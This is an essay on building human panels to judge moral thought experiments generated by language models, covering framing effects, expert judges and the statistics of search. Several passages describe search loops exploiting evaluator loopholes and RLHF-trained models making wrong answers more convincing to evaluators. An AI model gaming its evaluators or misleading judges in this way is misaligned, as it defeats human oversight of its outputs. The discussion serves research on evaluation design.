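# Designing panels that judge generated moral cases without being misled

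## What the panel decides and how a generated case can mislead it

Moral philosophers often test a general principle by applying it to hypothetical cases. If the principle requires an act that careful judges regard as wrong, the case is evidence against the principle. Philosophers have mostly written these cases by hand, a few at a time, but a language model can write them in very large numbers. A generated case is a hypothetical situation that a language model writes to test a stated principle. To find out which generated cases count against the principle, an organiser can show them to a panel of human judges.

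For each case, the panel decides whether the agent ought to perform the act that the principle requires, not whether the principle is true. A case refutes the principle when the judges, on good grounds, reach a different verdict from the one the principle implies. Most problems arise from the requirement of good grounds. Judges can reject an act because of how a sentence ends, which case they read just before, or which answer they sense the organiser wants. A false refutation occurs when the panel counts a case against the principle only because of a morally irrelevant feature of the case or its presentation.

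### How a case counts against a principle

Bartels (2008), who studied utilitarian judgement experimentally, describes applying the principle that one ought to do what saves the most lives by counting the lives each option saves and choosing accordingly. Utilitarianism is broader because it counts everyone's welfare, not only their survival. The narrower principle is convenient for testing because working out what it requires takes only counting.

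Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* gives a case for testing the principle. Carl is standing on a pier and sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can save them only by making loud noises, which would draw the shark towards him. The shark would then kill a fisherman who is swimming between it and Carl. Five is more than one, so the principle implies that Carl ought to make the noise.

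The argument against the principle has two premises. The first is that if the principle is true, Carl ought to divert the shark. The second is that it is false that he ought to. Together they entail that the principle is false. The first premise can be checked by counting, so the argument's success depends on the second, which the panel supplies. Judges can supply it without thinking the act wrong, because someone who believes that Carl may divert the shark but has no duty to also denies that he ought to.

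Horvath and Wiegmann asked people how far they agreed that Carl should make loud noises, using a sentence with two alternative endings. Some read that this would result in "the five swimmers being saved", others that it would result in "the fisherman being killed". All of them had already read in the story that diverting the shark saves the five and kills the fisherman, so each ending repeated half of what they knew. Two descriptions are framings of one case when they leave every morally relevant fact unchanged. Under either ending here, Carl does the same thing, the principle requires it of him, and the same people live and die.

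Laypeople in their experiment nonetheless agreed significantly more when the sentence ended with the rescue of the swimmers. Suppose an organiser shows a panel only the ending about the fisherman, and a majority rejects the act, though a majority would have accepted it with the other ending. The organiser then records a refutation that depends on which ending the panel read. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the panel reads only the ending about the swimmers, a majority could accept the act, and the organiser would wrongly conclude that the principle survives a case that does count against it.

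### Why repeated search finds the judges' errors

An organiser with a language model will rarely stop at one batch of cases. It is natural to have the panel judge the batch, keep the cases that succeed, ask the model for variations on them, and repeat the process. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in mathematics. Its system, AlphaEvolve, keeps a population of computer programs. A language model writes modified versions of some of the better-scoring programs, a piece of code called the evaluator runs and scores each version, and the high-scoring versions are used to produce the next generation.

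For moral cases, the panel takes the evaluator's place, and the score is something like the share of judges who reject what the principle requires. A case can score high by exposing a fault in the principle or by misleading the judges. The score doesn't distinguish between these, so the loop keeps both kinds of case and produces variations on them. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the judges and without the language model representing their weaknesses, just as a breeder can select for thick coats without knowing any genetics.

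Georgiev and colleagues met the equivalent problem in mathematics, where an evaluator can be far stricter than any panel. They report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only a discrete version of a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a quantity staying positive. Others arose because the set-up relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. This second kind could also arise if a model predicts the panel's verdicts during the search to save money, because a case could then succeed by exploiting the predictor's weaknesses as well as the panel's.

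Even without a loop, generating many cases can be enough to produce false refutations. Suppose that a model generates 1,000 harmless cases, meaning cases that don't really count against the principle, and that the panel has a 0.5% chance of wrongly counting each one against it. The expected number of false refutations is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the panel would have to err on no more than about one harmless case in 20,000. If the errors are not independent, the expected number is still five, but the 99.3% no longer holds. For example, if many cases share the same misleading phrase, the errors will cluster, so more batches will have no errors and some will have many.

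These five errors are a tiny part of the 1,000 cases but may be a large part of the successes the organiser keeps. If the batch also contains two sound refutations and the panel recognises both, the list of successes has seven entries, of which five are false. If the organiser then breeds 1,000 new cases equally from the seven, about 714 descend from false refutations. If the inherited phrasing misleads the panel in one in five of those, the second round yields about 143 false refutations, up from five. The 0.5% and the one in five are invented figures, but the number of false refutations would rise for any figures where variations tend to inherit whatever made the parent succeed. A low error rate on ordinary cases therefore gives little assurance about cases that a search has selected, so organisers have reason to screen successes again in stages.

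Evidence from training language models on human approval points the same way but is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that such training made wrong answers to factual and programming questions more convincing to evaluators. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), agreed that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they found major bugs in the experiments and could not replicate the one setting they re-ran.

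### Programs trained to steer human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrate more directly, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, that a search can find and use human weaknesses. They first fitted a neural network to records of people doing a simple task, so that it predicted each person's next choice. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to push this simulated person towards a chosen result. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

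In the first task, volunteers repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which squares would carry a reward on each trial, but it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards, so it could not favor one by giving it more. The 157 volunteers still chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. The adversary tended to place the other square's rewards on trials where people were unlikely to choose that square, so they seldom saw those rewards.

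The second task is closer to a panel working through a list. Volunteers had to press a key when a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, not the number of each, and could not see how a given volunteer was responding. Volunteers made 11.7 errors on average under its order, compared with 9.5 under a random order. The third task was a ten-round investment game in which people decided how much money to entrust to a partner played by the adversary. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. Another, trained to equalise earnings, used the same method to bring about a fairer split.

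The volunteers in these experiments picked squares, pressed keys and invested small sums, but made no moral judgements. In two of the tasks, the adversary could also adjust its moves to what each person had just done, which a written case cannot do. The experiments therefore support the mechanism but don't show how often it would work on people judging Carl.

They do bear on one defence that organisers might be tempted to rely on alone, a fresh panel of judges whose earlier verdicts played no part in producing or selecting the cases. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversaries on people whose records had not been used to train the simulated chooser. In the task with the squares, most of the effect remained, falling from 76.4% against the simulation to 70% against the volunteers. New judges still have the weaknesses that people share, even though they lack the old judges' particular quirks.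 Those shared weaknesses may be narrow. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 analysis of trained adversaries, found that in a task of this type only the modelled response to unrewarded choices shifted significantly.

### Manipulative cases and surprising ones

A manipulative case produces false refutations, whether or not anyone intended it to. Being strange, upsetting or unexpected doesn't make a case manipulative, since a good refutation is often all three. For example, the principle of saving the most lives requires a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor if distributing his organs would save five patients. If judges reject the killing, and still reject it after the organiser rewrites the story in flat language and moves it to another place in the list, they have found an objection that the principle's supporters must answer, however lurid the first version was.

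Whether a changed verdict is an error depends on what changed it. If a generated variant of the shark case adds that Carl had promised to protect the fisherman, a different verdict is not an error, since many people think promises matter morally and a principle that ignores them can be criticized for that. If the variant instead gives the fisherman a name and a daughter waiting on the beach, a different verdict is harder to judge. The daughter's grief is a real consequence, which a utilitarian would count and the narrow principle does not, but the name only makes the fisherman more vivid. The two details need to be put in separate variants before anyone can tell which one changed the panel's verdict.

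A false refutation also leaves open whether the principle is true. Perhaps Carl should leave the shark alone. If so, a panel that reached this verdict because of the words "being killed" would be right, but its verdict would not be evidence for that answer.

### What counts as an error without an answer key

In the mathematical loop, someone can check a suspicious result by proof. Moral cases have no agreed answers, so an organiser needs another way to identify mistaken verdicts.

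One criterion for suspecting a verdict is inconsistency, where the verdict changes with a feature that all sides call irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, explains the reasoning with a runaway trolley, which people are more willing to divert when the question is worded in terms of saving five workmen than in terms of killing one. Someone who would call the act wrong under one wording and right under the other must be mistaken under one of them, even if we don't know which. In her terms, a frame determines a person's belief if changing only the frame would have led the person to hold an inconsistent belief.

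She also shows how to estimate the share of such verdicts from two groups that each saw one wording. If 90% call an act right under frame A and 20% do so under frame B, the difference is 70 percentage points, and a randomly chosen participant has a 70% chance of having given a verdict that the frame determined. That chance is an average across people who gave different verdicts. Of every 100 people who saw frame A, 90 called the act right, and 70 of those (78%) would have switched under frame B. None of the ten who called it wrong would have switched. The calculation assumes that the wording pushes everyone it moves in the same direction. If it pushed some people the other way, the two effects would partly cancel and the difference would understate the real share.

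Demaree-Cotton was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. She argues that the existence of an effect proves little until we know how often it determines the verdict, and she takes from him the suggestion that an error rate of around one half would be too high. That standard is far too lenient for a panel at the end of a search, though it may be sensible for a person forming one belief. The arithmetic above shows that an error rate of 0.5% can account for most of the successes in such a search.

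Requiring all sides to agree that a feature is irrelevant is demanding, and it should be. In the discussion beneath Horvath and Wiegmann's article, one reader suggested that talk of killing might suggest an intention to kill, which would make the wording morally relevant. Horvath answered that nothing in the story suggests such an intention. Wiegmann allowed that the reaction might be a good rule of thumb that fails in certain cases. An organiser can avoid having this argument after the vote by getting two parties to agree beforehand on which features are irrelevant: the refuter, who argues that a case defeats the principle, and the defender, who argues that it does not.

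The other criterion is whether judges withdraw their own verdicts. If a judge sees both endings of the shark case, notices that they describe the same act, and withdraws the earlier verdict, that is evidence that the verdict was a mistake. But people also withdraw sound verdicts when they feel pressed or want to appear consistent. The evidence is strongest when the judge can say which feature misled them and nobody has signalled a preferred answer.

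Neither criterion requires a belief in moral facts. Another reader objected that intuitions reveal only our own commitments, and Horvath replied that biases would still be a problem because they would often keep us from seeing what those commitments are. Under both criteria, however, a prejudice will pass as a sound verdict if every judge holds it under every wording and after any amount of thought.

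### Measuring an effect, and three ways to counter it

Horvath and Wiegmann used a between-subjects design, in which different people see each version. Nobody can compare the endings, so each answer is a first reaction to one of them. However, the organiser learns only how the groups differ, not which individuals the wording influenced. In a within-subjects design, the same people see every version. This identifies those individuals and usually requires fewer people, but judges who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which hides the effect. The design also introduces order effects, which are changes in the verdict on a case caused by the cases that came before it. Organisers deal with these by counterbalancing, which means showing different judges different orders so that no order is favoured.

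Researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

A d of 0.2 is usually called small and a d of 0.5 medium. Suppose judges rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that Carl should make the noise. If the average rating is 4.6 when the sentence ends with the swimmers and 3.8 when it ends with the fisherman, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then d = (4.6 − 3.8) / 1.6 = 0.5.

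Whether a difference of this size changes a panel's verdict depends on how the judges already lean. If the ratings follow a bell curve and a rating below 4 counts as rejection, about 35% of judges reject the act under the first ending and 55% under the second, so the majority flips. If the averages had been 6.0 and 5.2, the same d would have raised rejection from 11% to 23%, and the majority would have stayed the same. A search that keeps whatever wins a majority will therefore tend to collect cases on which judges were already almost evenly split, because a small shift in ratings can change the majority in those cases.

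A defence can act on such an error at three points. One is before the error occurs, by keeping judges from seeing what would mislead them. For example, an organiser might end the question about Carl with both results, or with neither. Blinding also prevents errors, by hiding from judges the principle under test, the hoped-for verdict or the origin of the case.

A defence can also reveal an error without preventing it. If the organisers show each half of the panel a different ending, either half can still be misled, but a gap between their judgments is a reason to distrust the result. The organisers can also plant cases whose right treatment they have agreed beforehand, and count how often the panel gets them wrong.

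A defence can also average the error out by combining verdicts so that mistakes in opposite directions cancel. This works well for errors that differ from judge to judge, but badly for anything that pushes all the judges the same way. If every judge reads the ending about the fisherman, a panel of 1,000 will measure the distorted figure of 55% more precisely than a panel of ten, but will come no closer to the figure that a different ending would have produced. Splitting the panel between the endings gives 45%. That figure no longer depends on which ending the generator produced, but it may not be the share of judges who would reject the act if no wording had influenced them.

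## Whether expert ethicists resist misleading cases better than lay judges

If lay judges change their minds about Carl when the ending of a sentence changes, an organiser may consider seating moral philosophers instead. Moral philosophers work with invented cases professionally, and many know the research on misleading wording. This might make them harder to mislead, an idea philosophers call the expertise defence. Several research groups have tested it by giving philosophers the kinds of cases that had misled other people.

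### The expertise defence and the problem of feedback

The defence began as a reply to experiments in which the wording or order of cases had changed people's verdicts. Nearly all the participants were students or other laypeople. In 2007 the philosopher Kirk Ludwig objected that philosophy is the discipline that trains people to carry out thought experiments and sort out the conceptual questions they raise, so the verdicts worth studying are those of philosophers. Timothy Williamson argued in 2011, in a passage quoted in Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, that we should initially presume that professional analytic philosophers have "substantially higher levels of skill in thought experimentation than laypeople do". Sceptics would need evidence to overturn that presumption.

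Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that defenders of philosophers' expertise often argue by analogy. They claim that laypeople's mistakes about moral cases should give us no reason to doubt philosophers, just as laypeople's mistakes about mathematics or physics give us no reason to doubt mathematicians or physicists.

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, replied that the expertise defence depends on the empirical claim that philosophical training protects people from these particular mistakes. They doubted this claim because experts in many other fields learn from clear, prompt feedback, as weather forecasters do when they find out the next day whether it rained. Ethicists get no such feedback on their judgments about moral cases. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argued that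 philosophers do get enough feedback on their intuitions. But if that feedback comes mainly from colleagues, it will teach philosophers to agree with them, which helps only if those colleagues are reliable.

Ludwig's version faces another difficulty in ethics. Kauppinen, who defends philosophers' use of strange cases, accepts that understanding moral concepts is not enough to tell right from wrong. A utilitarian and her critics understand the word "wrong" equally well and still disagree about which acts are wrong.

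A better grasp of concepts may not protect a reader from misleading words. Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot studied words with one dominant sense and other, rarer ones (*Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, Daily Nous, 2022). Someone who "sees" a friend's point, for example, isn't looking at anything, but the visual sense can still lead readers to conclusions that don't fit. They report that philosophers had greater conceptual competence than laypeople, but that it made no notable difference to this bias. The bias is strongest where a case separates features that normally go together, which many philosophical cases are designed to do. Their finding concerns comprehension in general, so we can only suspect that it extends to moral verdicts.

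### Framing effects in philosophers and other academics

*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Most people in both groups had doctorates, and about a fifth of the philosophers were professors specialising in ethics. Because the groups had similar amounts of education, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of philosophical training.

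In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under programme A. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this kind of pair famous in 1981, and researchers now call the effect prospect framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used a nuclear accident scenario with the same structure and pooled the answers to the two.

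In the scenario each participant read first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% did when it was about lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. By Demaree-Cotton's method, the wording determined the answers of about 47% of the philosophers and 40% of the other academics. The philosophers' figure is close to the 50% she considers too high.

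These answers might not have been mistakes. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and may also read the number of deaths as a minimum. The certain option would then really look better when described in terms of people saved than in terms of deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario, which each participant read with the opposite wording. Instead, answers to the second scenario moved towards the choice that people had tended to make in the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also expected experts to know that the numbers are exact, but they leave open that some other explanation could make the answers rational.

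### How large an expert advantage the study could have missed

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a slightly larger framing effect in philosophers than in other academics, but the difference was not significant. They reported the effect as an odds ratio, where the odds of choosing the gamble are the share of people who chose it divided by the share who didn't. Philosophers' odds were 7.9 times as high under the wording about deaths as under the wording about lives saved, and the other academics' odds were 6.4 times as high. How much this comparison tells us depends on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if one exists.

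The study had a 95% chance of detecting a difference between the groups equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.23, or its reciprocal, 0.81. That sounds like a very small difference, but the figure is on an unusual scale. The regressions code each factor as +1 or −1, and with this coding the figure must be raised to the fourth power to compare one group's framing effect with the other's:

1.23⁴ ≈ 2.3

If the odds ratio for the other academics was really 6.4, the study was very likely to detect a difference if the ratio for philosophers was 6.4 / 2.3 ≈ 2.8 or lower, but it could have missed a smaller advantage. The confidence interval is more informative. Its lower end, 0.93, becomes about 0.75 on the same conversion, so the data are hard to reconcile with philosophers having an odds ratio below about three quarters of the others', or 4.8 against 6.4. If opinion were evenly divided overall, those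 ratios would mean a gap between the two wordings of 37 percentage points for philosophers and 43 for the others, and an organiser would gain little by paying for such a difference.

Comparisons among the philosophers are much less precise. Of the 497, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects, 26% said they already had a stable opinion on these issues, and 13%, or about 65 people, claimed expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about stable opinions partly because Rini had discussed whether they might make a difference. They found no detectable reduction in framing or order effects in any of these groups, or among specialists in ethics. But these tests had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its odds ratio was at least 1.3 to 1.5, depending on the test. The same conversion turns those ratios into roughly threefold to fivefold differences in the size of the effect, so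 the tests could easily have missed expertise that halved it. However, the ethics specialists' results give little reason to expect such a reduction, because their order effects tended to be larger than other philosophers', though not significantly.

Evidence from other professions doesn't suggest that experts resist framing better either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than students did. They also cite a 1998 review of many framing experiments, which found no significant difference between types of participants.

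### Telling judges to reflect

Telling judges to slow down would be easy, and the same experiment tested this. Half the participants were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond if the scenario were changed or described differently. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with no upper limit. The median time spent on the first disease or nuclear scenario rose from 45 seconds to 77.

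The instruction did not detectably reduce the framing and order effects, even among philosophers. It was tested under nearly ideal conditions, since people were told to think about alternative descriptions just before they read a well-known example of misleading description.

Reflection did affect how participants rated a pair of trolley cases. In one, the agent diverts a runaway boxcar towards one person, and in the other, the agent pushes or drops someone into its path. Participants told to reflect gave both acts the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. They seem to have thought harder and drawn more distinctions while remaining just as susceptible to the irrelevant influences. A judge who has plainly thought about a case may therefore be just as easily misled by its wording as one who hasn't.

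The experiment tested just over a minute of private thought, not an hour of discussion or a procedure in which judges must rewrite the case in the opposite wording and answer again. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest looking elsewhere for remedies, such as in how the choice is presented or in training with feedback.

### Five biases in ethicists and laypeople

The shark case was one of five scenarios in Horvath and Wiegmann's preregistered experiment, each based on a well-known bias. To count as experts, participants needed a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and had to specialise or claim competence in ethics. Each participant read either all the versions expected to raise agreement with a moral claim or all those expected to lower it. Everyone read the scenarios in the same order.

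In the table, "yes" means a two-sided test found a significant effect. "Weak" means only a one-sided test did. A one-sided test is easier to pass because it counts only changes in the predicted direction.

| Scenario | What the two versions varied | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question about Carl ended with the rescue or the killing | Yes | No |
| Prospect | Lives saved or deaths, as in the disease problem | Yes | Yes |
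| Accounting | Mental accounting, or how people group gains and losses | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Whether the reader or someone else is the agent | No | No |
| Decoy | An extra option that can make another look better | Weak | Weak |

Across all five scenarios combined, the version presented significantly changed the answers of both moral philosophers and laypeople. The change was larger among laypeople, but not significantly so. The study's preprint, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020), nonetheless reports that moral philosophers were less biased in two scenarios, Focus and Prospect, with no significant difference in the other three.

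The evidence for an expert advantage in the shark case is fragile. Schwitzgebel asked whether the comparisons allowed for the number of tests, since five tests give five chances of a chance result. Wiegmann replied that they did not, and that after a correction the expert advantage on Prospect (p = .006) would remain significant but the one on Focus would not, though he still expected it to replicate. A broader test of whether the difference between the groups varies across scenarios narrowly missed significance (p = .064). For panel organisers, the ethicists' resistance to the words "the fisherman being killed" is therefore only a promising lead.

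The Prospect result is the statistically stronger one, but it conflicts with what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found with the same kind of scenario. The choice of comparison group may explain the conflict. Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople, while the earlier study compared philosophers with other highly educated people. If education or careful reading reduces the effect, ethicists could do better than the general public even if their ethical training made no difference. An organiser could then get the same benefit from careful readers in any profession. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the difference between the two results was due to chance, the materials or the populations.

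### Irrelevant options and a bias that did not replicate

A generator can also add to a case without changing its existing sentences. The philosopher Peter Unger suggested that people who think it wrong to push a heavy person in front of a train to save several others would change their minds if the story offered more options. *When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer) found no significant effect with Unger's materials but found one with an adapted version. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, 2020) tested moral philosophers as well as laypeople. The additional options led participants to rate pushing more favorably, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the laypeople.

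Suppose a variant of the shark case gives Carl another way to save the five swimmers that would kill two fishermen. The principle of saving the most lives still tells him to make the noise. If the worse alternative makes the noise seem acceptable, judges may approve an act they would otherwise have rejected, and a case that should have counted against the principle will appear to support it. The added option could also falsely refute a principle that forbids sacrificing one person for five. Using ethicists as judges is not known to prevent either error.

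Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, found that philosophers and students had opposite biases when judging themselves and others. Their participants read about a traveller whom a captain invites to shoot one captive so that nineteen others can go free. Some read that they were the traveller, and others that he was a man called Jim. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said they would be obliged to shoot and 53% said Jim would be. Among 62 professional philosophers, 36% said they would be obliged to shoot and 9% said Jim would be. Tobia and colleagues found a similar reversal in a trolley case when they compared 49 philosophers with students from an earlier study.

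This result is too weak to justify mixing the two groups on a panel so that their errors cancel. About 20 students read each version, so 19% is about four people. The Perspective scenario tested the same supposed bias, and neither group showed it. Horvath and Wiegmann, who also mention another failed replication, think it is probably not a real effect.

Tobia and colleagues also point out that philosophers might be more reliable than other people when no bias is at work, even if both groups are equally open to bias. This would be hard to show without agreed answers, and most of the methods philosophers favor for checking answers already rely on intuitions. The experiments therefore measure susceptibility to particular influences, not overall moral accuracy.

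### Why a search reduces the value of an expert advantage

These experiments used a few human-written cases, mostly built around biases already known from other participants. A search that scores cases by an expert panel's verdicts would select cases that exploit the experts' own weaknesses. If ethicists ignore the ending about the fisherman, variants that rely on it will score badly and drop out, while variants that rely on prospect framing or additional options can stay. Resistance to one influence therefore changes which misleading cases the search keeps, but may not make them much rarer.

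Even if experts were generally better at resisting misleading cases, false refutations could remain likely. If experts cut the 0.5% error rate in the earlier example to 0.3%, the expected number of false refutations would fall from five to three, but the chance of at least one would still be about 95%, assuming independent errors.

### Whether the experiments test the right skill

Kauppinen's main reply is that the experiments test philosophers outside the conditions in which they use their skill. Philosophers usually consider a case while working on a theoretical question, and compare it with cases that differ in one respect. They treat their first reaction as provisional, revising it when it conflicts with principles they have independent reason to accept or when colleagues criticise it, and they defer to specialists. On this view, nobody should expect philosophers to do better than anyone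 else on an isolated story in an online questionnaire.

The reply is partly persuasive. Participants in the 2015 study saw related cases and had a chance to think about variants, but they had no theory to test and nobody to argue with. A panel could provide both, but it would then be relying on its procedure, which might help lay judges too. The Brains Blog's *Forming Impressions* describes much of philosophy as philosophers talking one another into what they think are better intuitions, and adds that nobody has to count as an expert for this to work. A fluent speaker can also talk a group into a worse verdict, though.

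Revising verdicts to fit principles is a problem when the panel is testing one of those principles. Kauppinen himself says that cases can check a principle only if people can reach verdicts without inferring them from it. An expert who accepts a principle on which Carl ought to save the most lives may dismiss her own discomfort because it conflicts with that principle. That could be sensible when she is deciding what to believe overall, but it makes her verdict useless as an independent test. An expert known for opposing the principle may likewise dismiss an intuition that supports it.

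### Which jobs suit experts

The evidence that philosophers have an advantage is somewhat better for analytical skills, which bear most directly on a panel's other work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence substantially better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers, and another in which philosophers did better on short mathematical problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, respondents widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral matters but were more divided over whether they are better at judging them. A profession's view of its own skills is weak evidence, and neither reasoning study had people do a panel's work.

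One suitable job for expert ethicists is to work out what a principle implies, which is often harder than counting lives. The doctrine of double effect says roughly that one may not intend harm as a means to a good end, though one may sometimes cause a lesser harm as a side effect. In Judith Thomson's Loop case, a bystander can divert a trolley that threatens five people onto a side track that loops back to them. The five would survive only because the trolley would hit a large man on the way. Many people think the diversion is permissible. That verdict counts against the doctrine only if the bystander is using the man as a means, and Kauppinen says this is apparently the case. If an organiser gets this step wrong, even good judging will not correct the result.

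Experts can also look for missing facts. Philosophers who write trolley cases take care that the agent did not create the threat, nobody involved has forfeited any rights, and the outcome is certain. The shark case leaves open whether Carl attracted the shark, and judges who fill the gap differently are judging different cases. Horvath suggested in the discussion of his experiment that if laypeople had imagined an intention to kill, the ethicists' advantage would lie in understanding the case better. An organiser could give lay judges the same advantage by having an ethicist revise the text before they read it. Since experts can also misread words, the ethicist should compare several versions rather than trust a single reading.

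Experts should write down what the principle says and implies before they read a long run of generated cases, because reading particular cases shifted philosophers' views on a general principle in the 2015 study. After reading the cases, the philosophers said whether it is better or worse to harm one person in a direct, face-to-face way when doing so helps several others. Of those who had read about dropping someone through a trapdoor, 32% called it better, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing him. The other academics showed no detectable difference.

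This doesn't rule out giving ethicists some of the votes on a panel that includes other judges. But an ethicist who has worked out what the principle requires in a case also knows which verdict would refute it, so someone else should judge that case.

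## Presenting the same case in several framings

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, wording changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of other educated people, and telling participants to reflect didn't reduce the effect. An organiser can write each generated case in several framings, give them to different judges, and see whether the verdict changes. The judges don't have to be hard to mislead, but the framings must describe the same act in the same circumstances, and ensuring this is most of the work.

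### Writing framings that match

The organiser starts by listing the facts that every framing must preserve. For the shark case, these include who lives and dies under each option, how certain those outcomes are, what Carl knows and intends, what else he could do, and why the shark is there. The refuter and the defender should agree on the list before anyone writes a framing, because afterwards each will know which facts help their side.

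The framings can vary in valence, meaning whether a description mentions the good outcome or the bad one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that wording and order could influence how people resolved dilemmas about who would die, though the effects were not always large and were sometimes absent. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which presents a standardised set of dilemmas, has a method for writing a neutral version. Each dilemma uses both "kill" and "save" in the paragraph that describes the proposed act and its consequences, and neither word in the question. In a dilemma set aboard an aircraft, for example, the question refers to throwing one person out and keeping the others in the air. Similarly, a question about Carl would ask whether he ought to draw the shark away from the five swimmers and towards the fisherman. The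 panel still needs the two one-sided versions, because a neutral version alone can't show whether the verdict depends on wording.

Viewpoint is harder to vary without changing the facts. Some experimenters replace a named agent with "you" and treat the two versions as equivalent. Demaree-Cotton doubts that they are, because readers who imagine themselves in the story know much more about the agent's motives, abilities and likely distress than they would about a stranger's. A safer method is to keep Carl as the agent and tell the story from the pier in one version and from the water in another.

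To test vividness, the organiser can write one version in flat prose and another with added details that neither side thinks relevant, such as the cold of the water or the colour of the fisherman's cap. The versions that test valence alone should leave these details out, or nobody will know which difference changed the verdict.

The wording of the question can also vary, within limits. *It's not right but it's permitted* reports that researchers ask whether an act is appropriate, right, wrong or permissible as if the choice of word made no difference, and that the evidence on whether people treat these words alike is mixed. A panel testing the principle of saving the most lives can't swap them freely, because the principle implies that Carl ought to make the noise, not merely that he may. The panel can keep "ought" and change the sentence around it. One version can ask whether Carl morally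 ought to make the noise, and another whether it is false that he morally ought to. The word "morally" is worth including because Demaree-Cotton suspects that "should" on its own lets practical considerations affect the answer.

Combining two versions each of valence, vividness and question gives eight texts. If the organiser randomly assigns 80 judges evenly among them, each text has only ten readers, but each judge counts towards all three comparisons, so every comparison has 40 judges on each side.

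Before that happens, people who will not vote should check that the texts match. Some should read only one framing and answer factual questions about it, such as how many people die, whether Carl wants the fisherman dead, and whether he could have warned anyone. If the answers differ between framings, the framings do not yet present the same case. Others should read the framings side by side and look for facts that one adds or leaves out. Framings written by a language model need this check most, since a model asked for a livelier version can add a promise, a culprit or an escape route.

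### How large the effects are

Valence is the only one of these features with a large body of pooled evidence. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect was d = 0.50 when different people read each version. Students were about as susceptible as other people, and online participants about as susceptible as those tested in person, so switching between these groups is unlikely to reduce the effect.

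The published record probably exaggerates the effect. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, and a cluster of results lay right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim and fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing results until the small studies scatter evenly around the average. The correction added 93 results and lowered the estimate to d = 0.22, which is rough because the added results are guesses.

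Even the lower figure can change the majority verdict when judges are almost evenly split. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on the line between accepting and rejecting the act, a d of 0.22 means about 46% of judges reject it under one wording and 54% under the other. With d = 0.50, the figures are 40% and 60%.

These are averages, however, and the experiments' results varied more than chance would explain. McDonald and colleagues put the variance of the underlying effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. A wording two standard deviations above an average of 0.22 would have a d of about 0.85, and a search that keeps whatever wins votes will tend to find wordings from the high end of the range.

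It is less clear how far the estimate applies to cases like Carl's. McDonald and colleagues sorted 243 effect sizes by type of scenario, and 85% of them came from the original disease problem (116) or modified versions of it (91). The original problem asks people which programme they favour, and Demaree-Cotton left such studies out of her survey because choosing a course of action is different from judging it morally. The original problem also produced a larger average effect (0.55) than the other scenarios (0.46).

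### How many verdicts survive a change of framing

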